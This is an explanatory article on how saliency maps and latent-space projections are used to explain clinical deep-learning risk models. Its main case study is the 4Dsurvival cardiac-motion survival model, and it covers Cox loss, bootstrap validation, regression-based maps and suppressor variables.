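# Saliency maps and latent-space projections as explanations of clinical deep-learning models

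## What is there to explain in a clinical risk model?

A clinical risk model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, often a scan, and returns a risk score, a single number that is higher when the predicted outcome is worse. The score might be the patient's chance of dying within a year or of developing cancer within five. Many of the models that work from scans are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fitted to data from past patients rather than on rules written by doctors. The score comes without reasons, so researchers often try to explain it with one or both of two kinds of picture. A saliency map colours the parts of the scan, or of the organ, by their importance to the score. A projection is a scatter plot with one dot per patient, in which patients whom the network represents in similar ways should lie near each other.

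Scores of this kind already affect care. Clairity Breast, the first image-only model of breast cancer risk that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized, estimates five-year risk from a mammogram. It was trained on 421,499 mammograms, according to *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. In a later study of more than 245,000 mammograms, cancer incidence was 5.9% among women with a score above 3.0% and 1.3% among women with a score below 1.7%. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, count a five-year risk of 1.7% or more as increased and link it to extra imaging and preventive measures. Constance Lehman, the study's senior author, says the model detects changes in breast tissue that "the human eye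 can't see". A radiologist who doubts a score therefore gains little by looking at the mammogram again.

### From a scan to a score

A neural network receives a scan as a list of numbers, either the brightness of each pixel or measurements that other software has taken from the images. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit does a small sum: it multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result, usually after replacing a negative result with zero. For inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, a unit gives

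$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A training program runs the network on patients whose outcomes the researchers know, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller, many thousands of times over.

Somewhere before the output, many networks narrow. In a model that predicts death from heart motion, Bello, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning cardiac motion analysis for human survival prediction*, started from 11,514 numbers per patient and compressed them into a list of somewhere between 5 and 20, with an automatic search choosing the exact length. Such a short list is the patient's latent code (papers on larger models tend to call it an embedding). The layers that produce it are the encoder, and all possible codes together form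 the latent space. The last step in the heart-motion model is a plain weighted sum of the code $z_1$ to $z_k$:

$$\text{risk score} = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_kz_k$$

Any information about a patient that can affect the score has to pass through the few numbers in the latent code, so researchers who want to understand a model often start there.

### Why the weights are hard to read

Reading the weights instead of the pictures is difficult, partly because there are so many of them. The heart-motion network's first hidden layer had between 75 and 250 units. If every input connects to every unit, that layer alone has between roughly 860,000 and 2.9 million weights.

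A bigger problem than size is that the same weight can have different effects in different patients. For example, a network with a single unit might compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and double the result to get the score. In a patient with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 3$, raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the score from 4 to 6. In a patient with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the unit outputs zero, and raising $x_1$ by 1 changes nothing. With several layers of such units, an input has no fixed effect to look up. Bello and colleagues give this as their reason for making a saliency map, writing that a network of stacked nonlinear steps "does not lend itself to straightforward assessment" of which inputs matter.

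The latent code is much shorter than the list of weights but not much easier to interpret. Training lowers the overall error without assigning one number to wall thickness and another to scar tissue, so properties may be mixed within one number or spread over several. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, encountered this problem in a large general-purpose model of abdominal CT scans. They describe the disease markers in its codes as entangled. To separate them, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrote the image codes as 343 features that a person could study one at a time.

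Even a model that is just one weighted sum can mislead someone who reads its weights. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model puts weight on age only to correct the blood pressure reading. Statisticians call a variable used this way a suppressor variable.

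### Two pictures, and how much each one covers

Most researchers leave the trained network as it is and add an explanation afterwards, an approach called post hoc explanation. The alternative is a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, of which 305 relied on post hoc methods, only 21 used models that were interpretable by design, and the rest mixed the two. Of the 305, 163 explained the model mainly with visualizations.

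A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each part of the input by its importance to the model's output and shows the scores as colours. *Mammo-AGE*, for instance, describes a network that estimates a woman's breast age from a mammogram, and a map made by blacking out patches of the breast to find which tissue the estimate depends on.

A projection shows patients rather than anatomy. Plotting a code of ten numbers would take ten axes, so software reduces it to two numbers while trying to keep similar codes close together. *Deep Learning Model for Osteoporosis Screening From Chest Radiographs* used a projection to compare how X-rays from different hospitals were distributed inside the model, and heatmaps to show the image regions that mattered for the screening result. The heart-motion study also has both kinds of picture, and the dots in its projection are coloured by how long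 each patient survived.

An explanation can also be global, applying to the whole model, or local, applying to one patient. In Haufe and colleagues' notation, a global method assigns the inputs a list of importance values $\mathbf{e}$ that is the same for every patient, while a local method assigns a list $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})$ that depends on the patient's data $\mathbf{x}$. In their example, a network predicts death in intensive care from characteristics such as age and earlier illnesses. Age has a single global importance for the model, but its local importance may be high for one patient and very low for the next, as with $x_1$ in the two-patient example above.

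The saliency map of the heart-motion model is global, since a single map covers all 302 patients. A heatmap over one woman's suspected tumour is local. *Mammo-AGE* provides an intermediate case, with separate maps for five age groups and four grades of breast density. Projections are harder to classify as global or local. Each patient has a dot, but the arrangement of the dots describes the whole group, and a dot's position does not explain that patient's score.

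### Four questions

People who look at one of these pictures often take it as the answer to any of four questions:

- Which inputs vary with the score?
- Which inputs does the model use?
- Where is the disease?
- Is this prediction right?

An input is associated with the score if the two vary together across patients. Associations can be found by statistical analysis of a set of patients, without rerunning the model. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes correlating a model's output with clinical variables as standard practice in medical image analysis. The model uses an input if changing that input alone changes the score. Testing this requires running the model again on altered data. The same paper does so with a sliding window, recording how the output changes as particular features come into view.

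The location of the disease does not depend on the model, and doctors determine it from anatomy, biopsies and their own reading of the scan. Whether a prediction is right depends on what happens to the patient, but one patient's outcome seldom shows whether a risk score was right, since a woman with a 2% risk who develops cancer does not prove the 2% wrong. A doctor with a patient in the room still most wants to know whether the prediction is right. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for image models, write that an ideal explanation should also indicate why the model might be wrong and help a doctor find the cause of the error.

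An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a model predicts death from how far two parts of the heart wall move with each beat: the outer wall of the right ventricle, and the septum, which divides the right side from the left. After training, the model's score equals 20 minus twice the septum's movement in millimetres.

| Patient | Outer wall (mm) | Septum (mm) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
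| A | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 16 |

The two walls weaken together, so both are equally strongly associated with the score. If patient D's outer-wall value changes from 4 to 10, the score stays at 16. If the septum value changes from 2 to 8, the score drops to 4. The model therefore uses the septum and ignores the outer wall. All four patients have blocked arteries in the lungs, and the heart is weak from pumping against the blockage, so the disease is in neither wall. Patient D also moved during the scan, which spoiled the measurement. D's septum really moves 8 mm, so the score should have been 4. A map that marked the septum would correctly show what the model used for D, even though D's score was wrong.

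Published maps can address different ones of these questions, even when they have the same name. Bello and colleagues made theirs by relating the score, across patients, to the amount of motion at each point of the heart, which measures association. *Integrating computed tomography image features improves clinical prediction models*, a study of survival in 1,360 people with cancer of the upper throat, presents its saliency maps as a way to see which regions most influenced the predictions, which is a claim about what the model uses.

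In real data too, a model's internal representation can contain information that contributes little to its predictions. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, an interpretability company's account of its own work, examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Simple tests on the model's representation could recover both the length of the fragments and their methylation, a chemical marking on the DNA. Goodfire then traced which components of the representation drove the diagnosis. Nine of them accounted for most of the performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The company adds that fragment length might reflect the disease or how the samples were collected, and that only laboratory work can determine which.

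### What people want explanations for

Haufe and colleagues contrast a regulator who wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects a decision, a physician who wants to be sure that a model does not depend on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer who wants to know which inputs could be removed. They argue that no single explanation can serve all three.

Checking a model means comparing what it uses with what doctors already know. A radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis based on the patch of tissue she had picked out herself, and might dismiss one based on a patch she knew to be harmless. Such checks are useful because models can rely on the wrong features. *From Explainable to Explained AI* lists a survival model that could predict from patterns specific to each medical centre, and a COVID-19 model that focused on technical artefacts in the CT scan. *Evaluating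 Explainability* adds that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, and that whoever deploys a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output.

Others hope to learn new biology from the model. They welcome features that surprise experts, even though such features would count against the model if the aim were to check it. Holland and colleagues tested features from CT scans, radiology reports and blood tests against 141 later diseases. They found 397 features that predicted at least one disease, and about three quarters of the associations held up in patients from a second site. Radiologists had not consistently reported nearly half of the predictive imaging features. These associations with later diagnoses are candidates for research and do not yet establish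 mechanisms. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) proposes sorting such candidates by whether several independently built models yield the same explanation, since that agreement would make the explanation more likely to reflect the cause of a disease.

Answering the four questions is not enough to choose a treatment target. If a model uses a feature, changing its value in the input changes the score, but a doctor needs to know whether changing the feature in the patient would help. In *MRI-Based Deep Learning Guides Multi-Omics Discovery of NBPF4 as a Therapeutic Target*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a network to sort breast tumours into high and low risk of spreading to the lymph nodes. They compared gene activity between the two groups and used protein and genetic data to narrow 51 genes to one, NBPF4. They then showed in cells and animals that raising the gene's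 activity made tumours grow and spread, and that a candidate compound, MK-886, suppressed this effect. The study also includes heatmaps that highlight the edge of the tumour and its uneven core, but the researchers found the gene by comparing the risk groups, and the evidence that it matters for treatment comes from the laboratory experiments.

The remaining purpose is to reassure the person who has to act on the score. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly.

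## How were the map and projection of a heart-motion model made?

Bello and colleagues trained their heart-motion network, 4Dsurvival, on 302 patients with pulmonary hypertension, a disease in which the pressure in the arteries from the heart to the lungs is too high. These patients also had signs of long-standing blood clots in those arteries. The right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs, has to work against the extra pressure and may eventually fail. All the patients came to a single London service between 2004 and 2017, and 85 of them (28%) had died by the end of follow-up in November 2017. Treatment depends on each patient's risk, and doctors usually judge the heart's part in that risk from simple measurements such as the volume of the ventricle. The researchers wanted to know whether the full pattern of the ventricle's motion would predict death better.

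### From an MRI scan to 11,514 numbers

This kind of cardiac MRI scan is a set of short films, each showing one slice of the beating heart. Bello and colleagues divided the heartbeat into 20 time points. A neural network, separate from the heart-motion model, labelled the heart's chambers and walls at each time point, a step called segmentation. It had been trained on hand-labelled scans. The slices were 10 mm apart, too coarse for a smooth surface, so the software fitted detailed heart shapes from more than 1,000 high-resolution scans to the labels. Other software then tracked how the tissue moved between time points.

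Each patient had 20 meshes, each with 18,028 vertices. The software aligned every heart to a common template, so a given vertex marks the same anatomical place in every patient and at every time point. The saliency map depends on this alignment because it compares the same vertex across patients. To shorten the input, the researchers reduced each mesh to 202 vertices on the right ventricle.

The network's inputs are the displacements of the 202 vertices from their positions at the first time point, measured along three axes at each of 19 later time points. This gives 57 numbers per vertex and 11,514 in total. The inputs describe how the ventricle moves but not its starting shape.

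Errors in the segmentation or tracking cause errors in these numbers. *Artificial intelligence to enhance clinical value across the spectrum of cardiovascular healthcare* (Gill, Karwath and colleagues, 2023) reports the segmentation's Dice coefficient in 831 healthy people. This coefficient is 0 when two outlines do not overlap and 1 when they match exactly. It was 0.92 for the cavity of the right ventricle but 0.76 for its wall, which is thin and hard to outline. In 20 patients with pulmonary hypertension, automatic and manual measurements did not differ significantly.

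### One network, two tasks

4Dsurvival is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short latent code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The encoder takes the 11,514 displacements through a hidden layer to the code, and a decoder goes back through another hidden layer to 11,514 outputs. In the final version, the automatic search chose hidden layers of 78 units and a code of 13 numbers. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list of displacements for patient $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the rebuilt list, the reconstruction loss is the average squared difference over the $n$ patients:

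$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i \rVert^2$$

The training program sets a random selection of the inputs to zero at every step, but still compares the output with the complete original. An autoencoder trained this way is called a denoising autoencoder. The search selected a share of 71%, which leaves the encoder about 3,300 of its 11,514 inputs at a time. The network can still rebuild the missing motion because neighbouring parts of the heart wall move together. Zeroing inputs also discourages the network from depending heavily on any one vertex, since that vertex's numbers are usually missing.

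An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct motion might not keep the details that predict survival. Bello and colleagues therefore added a second branch, which calculates the risk score $r_i$ as a weighted sum of the 13 numbers in the code. Because this step is linear, only the encoder is hard to interpret.

### Learning from patients who are still alive

A network that predicts survival cannot simply learn each patient's date of death, because 217 of the 302 patients had no recorded death. These patients are called censored, meaning the researchers knew only that each had survived up to a certain date. Patients who had surgery also counted as censored from the date of the operation. Half of all patients had 371 days of follow-up or less, and only 100 were still under observation three years after their scan.

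Leaving out the censored patients would discard most of the data and make the disease look deadlier than it is. Treating the end of follow-up as a death would be wrong too. The usual solution is the Cox model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972. It compares patients only at the moments when one of them dies. Let $R_i$ be the group still under observation just before patient $i$ dies, including patient $i$. Given that someone in the group dies at that moment, the model's probability that it is patient $i$ is

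$$P_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in R_i} e^{r_j}}$$

The survival loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all the deaths:

$$L_{\text{surv}} = -\sum_{i\ \text{died}} \log P_i = -\sum_{i\ \text{died}} \Big( r_i - \log \sum_{j \in R_i} e^{r_j} \Big)$$

For example, suppose three patients with scores of 2, 1 and 0 are under observation when one dies. If the patient with a score of 2 dies, the model gave that event a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.41. If the patient with a score of 0 dies, the probability was 9%, and the loss is 2.41. Training therefore raises the scores of patients who die early relative to the scores of those who outlive them. A censored patient stays in the comparison group until follow-up ends.

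Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A score one point higher means about 2.7 times the hazard, which is the rate of dying at any given moment among those still alive. By assumption, this ratio stays constant over time. Unlike the five-year percentage from a breast cancer model, a 4Dsurvival score alone does not give the probability that a patient will die by a certain date.

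Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{rec}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{surv}}$$

The search set $\alpha$ to 0.6. The latent code is therefore a compromise between reconstructing the motion and predicting survival, and some of what it contains helps to rebuild the motion but may have little to do with survival. Because the two losses are on different scales, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 does not mean that reconstruction makes up 60% of the training objective.

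### How well the score ranked patients

Bello and colleagues measured accuracy with the concordance index, or C, which checks whether patients who die sooner have higher scores. It uses only pairs of patients where the data show who died first. A patient who died after a year can be paired with one who was alive at three years, but not with one whose follow-up ended after six months, since that patient could have died before or after the first.

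$$C = \frac{\text{pairs in which the patient who died first has the higher score}}{\text{pairs in which it is known who died first}}$$

A model that ranks every pair correctly gets 1, and one that assigns random scores gets about 0.5. The heart-motion model's C of 0.75 means that it put three out of four usable pairs in the right order. In its announcement of the study, *AI analysis learns to predict survival from the movement of your heart*, the MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences wrongly describes this as correctly predicting a patient's prognosis 75% of the time.

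4Dsurvival reached a C of 0.86 on the patients used for training. Bello and colleagues call this the apparent accuracy and treat it as inflated, with good reason, since a network this large can partly memorize its patients. The first hidden layer alone has about 900,000 weights, or more than 10,000 for every death in the data.

To estimate the inflation, they used a method called the bootstrap. They drew 302 patients at random from the original 302, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some patients appeared several times and others not at all. They trained a new network on this sample, including a new search for its settings, and measured C both on the sample and on the original 302 patients. The amount by which the first figure exceeds the second is the optimism. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times and subtracted the average optimism from the apparent accuracy:

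$$C_{\text{corrected}} = C_{\text{apparent}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100}\left(C_b^{\text{sample}} - C_b^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The corrected C was 0.75. Three simpler Cox models, with the same correction, did worse:

| Model | Apparent C | Corrected C (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4Dsurvival | 0.86 | 0.75 (0.70–0.79) |
| Volumes and pumping fraction of the right ventricle | 0.60 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) |
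| Strain (how much the heart muscle stretches and shortens) | 0.64 | 0.61 (0.57–0.66) |
| Imaging measurements plus clinical risk factors | 0.66 | 0.64 (0.57–0.70) |

The clinical factors in the last model were age, sex, distance walked in six minutes, severity of symptoms and pressure in the lung arteries. The network did better than each of the three models, and the differences were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.0012 to 0.016. In their 2018 preprint, Bello and colleagues had reported a corrected C of 0.73 using 50 bootstrap samples, and had compared the network only with the volume model.

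The correction took 0.11 off the network's accuracy but no more than 0.03 off any of the simpler models, so overfitting matters much more for the network. The network's correction may also be too small. A bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the original patients, so most patients in each test were also in the training sample. A network that memorizes them will do well on the test, and the correction will underestimate the optimism. Bello and colleagues cite statistical work that finds the method nearly unbiased, and their supplement compares it with nested cross-validation, which keeps test patients out of training, but they kept the bootstrap figure as their main result.

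### Making the saliency map

The network takes in 57 numbers per vertex, but a coloured map needs one. Bello and colleagues got from the 57 to the one in four steps:

1. For each patient, they calculated how far each vertex was from its starting point at each of the 19 later time points. A vertex that had moved 3 mm along one axis and 4 mm along another was 5 mm away.
2. They averaged the 19 distances, which left one number per vertex and 202 per patient.
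3. For each vertex separately, they fitted a straight line through the data of all 302 patients, with the average distance as the input and the network's risk score as the output. They did this 202 times.
4. They took the slope of each line, dropped its minus sign if it had one, and coloured the vertex accordingly on a template of the right ventricle.

If $m_{iv}$ is the average distance for patient $i$ at vertex $v$, each regression has the form

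$$r_i = a_v + b_v m_{iv} + \text{error}$$

and the map shows $|b_v|$. The colour scale is logarithmic and runs from 0.001 to 0.02, so doubling a slope shifts the colour by the same amount anywhere on the scale. A linear scale would have made most differences among the weaker vertices invisible.

These steps discard the direction of the motion, its timing within the heartbeat, and whether more motion went with a higher or a lower score. They also use 202 averages that the network never received. The researchers never altered a patient's motion and ran the network again. They could have, because *4DSurvival in PH*, a set of working notes from the group, gives the location of the saved network and suggests using it for new predictions or for a closer study of its weights.

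Bello and colleagues concluded that the map shows the contribution of "spatially distant but functionally synergistic regions" of the right ventricle to survival. This claim is stronger than the procedure supports, because the regressions measure only the association between motion and the risk score. They don't show that motion in these regions contributed to the model's prediction, let alone that it affects how long patients live.

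In earlier work by the same group, Dawes, De Marvao and colleagues (2017) used a simpler machine-learning method and found that patients did worse when the septum and the outer wall of the right ventricle contracted less effectively and the base of the heart moved less along its length. This makes it plausible that distant regions matter together. However, the 2017 finding specifies a direction of motion and links less of it to worse outcomes, and readers cannot recover either detail from the 4Dsurvival map.

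### Making the projection

To make the projection, Bello and colleagues used Laplacian eigenmaps to reduce each patient's 13-number latent code to two numbers, which they plotted as a dot. Training shaped the code partly to predict survival, but the risk score does not directly set a dot's position. Next to the plot, the researchers showed the moving ventricles of two patients from opposite ends of the risk range.

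The colour of each dot shows the time from the scan to the patient's death or, for a censored patient, to the last follow-up. Any time above seven years gets the same colour as seven years. Only 85 of the 302 patients died, so the other 217 dots (72%) show how long the researchers followed a patient, not how long that patient lived. A patient who died a year after the scan has the same colour as one who was scanned a year before the study closed and was still alive at the end.

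Bello and colleagues concluded that the codes show "distinct patterns of clustering according to survival time", and they offered this as evidence that the network had learned features that distinguish patients. They described the pattern as evident from the plot and gave no numerical measure of the clustering. Both pictures include every patient in the study, and the final network had trained on all of them, so there were no held-out patients in whom to check whether the same regions would stand out or the same clusters would form.

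The paper describes the predictions as "fully automated and interpretable" on the basis of the two pictures. The institute's announcement also says that doctors can interpret the algorithm's outputs, but the study did not test this with doctors.

### Has anyone tested the model elsewhere?

Bello and colleagues name the lack of external validation (a test on patients from other hospitals) as the main limitation of their study. The bootstrap cannot replace such a test, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 302 people, scanned at one centre on one type of machine. If the network had learned a quirk of that centre, this would improve its results in all 100 repetitions. Declan O'Regan, the senior author, said in the institute's 2019 announcement that the team would next work with centres in the UK and Europe to evaluate the algorithm on larger groups of patients.

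There seems to be no published result of such a test. When Gill and colleagues presented the model as a case study in 2023, they still gave the internally validated C of 0.75. The contributors included O'Regan and another of the model's developers, Jinming Duan. They advise against relying on internal validation alone and cite a review in which only 25 of 82 deep-learning studies had an external test. In *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the group's 2017 model and its segmentation method, but not 4Dsurvival, in their table of cardiac MRI studies. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Multi-Omics Integration in the Precision Management of Pulmonary Hypertension* (August 2026), describes the field's evidence as still mostly retrospective, from single centres or only internally validated.

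Researchers can hold some patients out of training even in a rare disease. In *Machine learning cardiac-MRI features predict mortality in newly diagnosed pulmonary arterial hypertension*, Alabed, Uthoff and Zhou (2022) trained a different model on 516 of 723 registry patients and kept the other 207 for validation.

The London group extended 4Dsurvival in *Joint analysis of clinical risk factors and 4D cardiac motion* (Jin, Savioli and colleagues, 2019), adding eight clinical factors to the network, among them age, walking distance and the volumes of the right ventricle. They used the same patients and again relied only on the bootstrap for validation. Two of their three designs did no better than the original network, which had a C of 0.80 in their analysis. The third, which passed the code and the clinical factors through an extra hidden layer, reached 0.83, a significant but small improvement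 (p = 0.04). When the researchers replaced the clinical factors with random numbers, this design still reached 0.81. At least some of the gain may therefore come from the extra layer, or from settings chosen separately for this design, rather than from the clinical information.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the clinical factors in the latent code, using the design that feeds both the factors and the code directly into the risk score. No number in the code had a correlation above 0.2 with any clinical factor, about the level they found for random noise. The clinical factors together explained only 2% of the variation in the risk score, while the code explained 84%. This is surprising because the factors included the right ventricle's ejection fraction, the share of its blood it pumps out with each beat, which depends on how the ventricle moves. The code may contain prognostic information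 that the standard measurements miss. It may also partly reflect chance patterns in 302 patients. Only a test on new patients could distinguish between these explanations.

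## What does a per-vertex regression map measure?

The saliency map of the heart-motion model consists of 202 slopes, one for each vertex, from regressions of the risk score on average motion at that vertex. Bello and colleagues describe each slope as "the effect of motion at a vertex on predicted risk", but a slope measures only the linear association between the two across patients.

### What goes into a slope

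Regression picks the line with the smallest total squared error. If $m_{iv}$ is the average motion of patient $i$ at vertex $v$, and $r_i$ is the patient's risk score, it picks the intercept $a_v$ and the slope $b_v$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (r_i - a_v - b_v m_{iv})^2$$

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $a_v$ and $b_v$ are both zero. The derivative for $a_v$ gives $a_v = \bar{r} - b_v\bar{m}_v$, where the bars mean averages over all patients. Putting this into the sum and setting the derivative for $b_v$ to zero gives

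$$b_v = \frac{\sum_i (m_{iv}-\bar{m}_v)(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sum_i (m_{iv}-\bar{m}_v)^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m_v, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(m_v)}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if patients with above-average motion at the vertex tend to have above-average scores, and negative if they tend to have below-average scores. The variance in the denominator measures how much motion there varies between patients. The map shows only the slope's absolute value. Because the score is the logarithm of a hazard ratio, a value of 0.02, the top of the map's colour scale, means that each extra unit of motion goes with a hazard about 2% higher or lower.

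The network contributes only its 302 scores to the formula, not its weights. Any other model that gave these patients the same scores would produce the same map, even if its scores depended on only one corner of the ventricle. In the hypothetical example where the score depends only on the septum, both heart walls get a slope of −2, even though the outer wall has no effect on the score.

Blank areas on the map can also mislead, because the slope at a vertex can be zero even when the score depends strongly on motion there. This can happen when the patients at highest risk are those whose wall moves either very little or very far at that vertex, since the two groups pull the fitted line in opposite directions.

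### Suppressor variables

A model can also put a large weight on a feature that has no association with the score being predicted. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives an example from brain imaging. Suppose a model predicts a person's cognitive ability from two measurements. The first equals the ability minus the amount of head motion in the scanner, and the second equals the head motion. Adding the two gives the ability exactly, so a perfect model puts a weight of 1 on each. Someone reading the weights would conclude that both measurements relate to cognition, but the second measures only head motion.

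Head motion is a suppressor variable here, like age in the earlier blood-pressure example. Its weight can exceed that of the informative feature. For example, if the second measurement picked up head motion at a tenth of its strength, the model would need a weight of 10 to cancel it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, cite work on such variables from as early as 1941. They warn that a clinician who sees a large weight on a suppressor variable may wrongly conclude that it affects disease risk.

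Such a model uses the suppressor in the sense that changing only the head-motion input changes the output. But if the person really moves more, both measurements change, the changes cancel, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues (2026) use examples like this to question what it means for a model to base a decision on a feature. They argue that an importance method should at least have what they call the statistical association property, meaning that it marks a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Model weights lack this property.

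### From weights to activation patterns

A way around the problem came from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two lists of numbers that belong to the same linear model. The extraction filter is the list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that the model applies to the measurements $\mathbf{x}$ to get its output, $s = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$. The activation pattern $\mathbf{a}$ describes the reverse direction, that is, how strongly the output signal shows up in each measurement:

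$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{a}s + \text{noise}$$

If the noise is uncorrelated with the output, only one pattern fits, and they prove that it is

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_x\mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_x$ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. The variance of the output is the same for every measurement, so it doesn't affect the relative sizes, and researchers often drop it and call the covariances themselves the activation pattern. The slope at a vertex has the same covariance on top but the variance of that vertex's motion underneath. The heart map is therefore an activation pattern with each value divided by the variance of its own vertex.

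The proof covers linear models. The heart-motion network is not linear, and the average distances on the map are not among its inputs. The covariance still measures association with the score, but it no longer has to describe how the score's signal spreads over the heart. For such cases Haufe and colleagues point to a more general quantity, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM). It starts from the expected score of patients who share a given value of the feature, and measures how much that expectation varies, as a standard deviation, across the values that occur. The feature can be anything computed from the inputs, including average motion. If the expected score follows a straight line, FIRM at a vertex equals

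$$|b_v| \times \mathrm{SD}(m_v)$$

so multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of the motion would give the heart map a definition that also holds for a nonlinear network.

### A worked example

The 2013 paper includes a small example in which every number can be checked by hand. A classifier has to tell whether a person is imagining a movement of the left or the right hand, using recordings from two channels. The average recording is (1.5, 0) for one hand and (−1.5, 0) for the other, so only channel 1 differs between the two. Within each class, the covariance matrix of the noise is

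$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear classifier gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of 2. Channel 2 contains no information about the hand, but its noise tends to go down when channel 1's goes up, so adding it cancels part of the noise in channel 1. The correlation with the correct answer rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum.

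To get the slopes, take both classes together in equal numbers. The gap between the class averages adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of channel 1, which becomes 3.27. With the score $s = x_1 + 2x_2$, the covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, s) = 3.27 + 2(-0.30) = 2.67$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, s) = -0.30 + 2(0.15) = 0$$

The slopes are $2.67/3.27 = 0.82$ for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, so channel 2 is blank on a regression map even though it has the larger weight.

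We now add two channels that the model ignores. One is a copy of channel 1 with added noise of variance 0.33. The other is channel 1 divided by ten, as if someone had recorded it in centimetres instead of millimetres.

| Channel | Model weight | Variance | Covariance with score | Slope | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.27 | 2.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 (suppressor) | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
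| Noisy copy of 1 | 0 | 3.60 | 2.67 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Copy of 1 at one tenth | 0 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 8.2 | 0.90 |

The noisy copy has almost the same slope as the original, although altering it would leave the score unchanged. The scaled copy has the steepest slope, ten times that of channel 1, only because its numbers are small. Covariance has the opposite bias and makes the scaled copy look ten times less important. Correlation, which is the slope after expressing both variables in units of standard deviation, is the same for channel 1 and the scaled copy.

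### What the map does well

For some purposes, a map of associations is more useful than a map of weights. A cardiologist who wants to know how the hearts of high-risk patients move doesn't need to see a vertex that only helps to cancel noise, and a regression map can leave it blank. A regression map can also mark every region associated with high risk. A map of weights may miss some of these regions because training can pick one of two equally informative measurements and leave out the other (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*).

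Haufe and colleagues compared activation patterns with classifier weights using simulated recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of channels. The signal was present in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the signal, covered the upper left and upper right. Across 100 datasets, the activation patterns of three classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout of the signal, while their weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76. All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and they varied much more between datasets than the activation patterns did. In a later benchmark with a similar layout, Wilming and colleagues found that covariance patterns had near-perfect scores, while weights marked the distractor's corner.

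The patterns were also easier to interpret than the weights in real recordings. The 2013 team analysed brain waves from a person resting with closed eyes and tried to explain each map by a single electrical source inside the brain. The fit was almost perfect for the patterns, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and poor for the weights, at 0.27 to 0.56.

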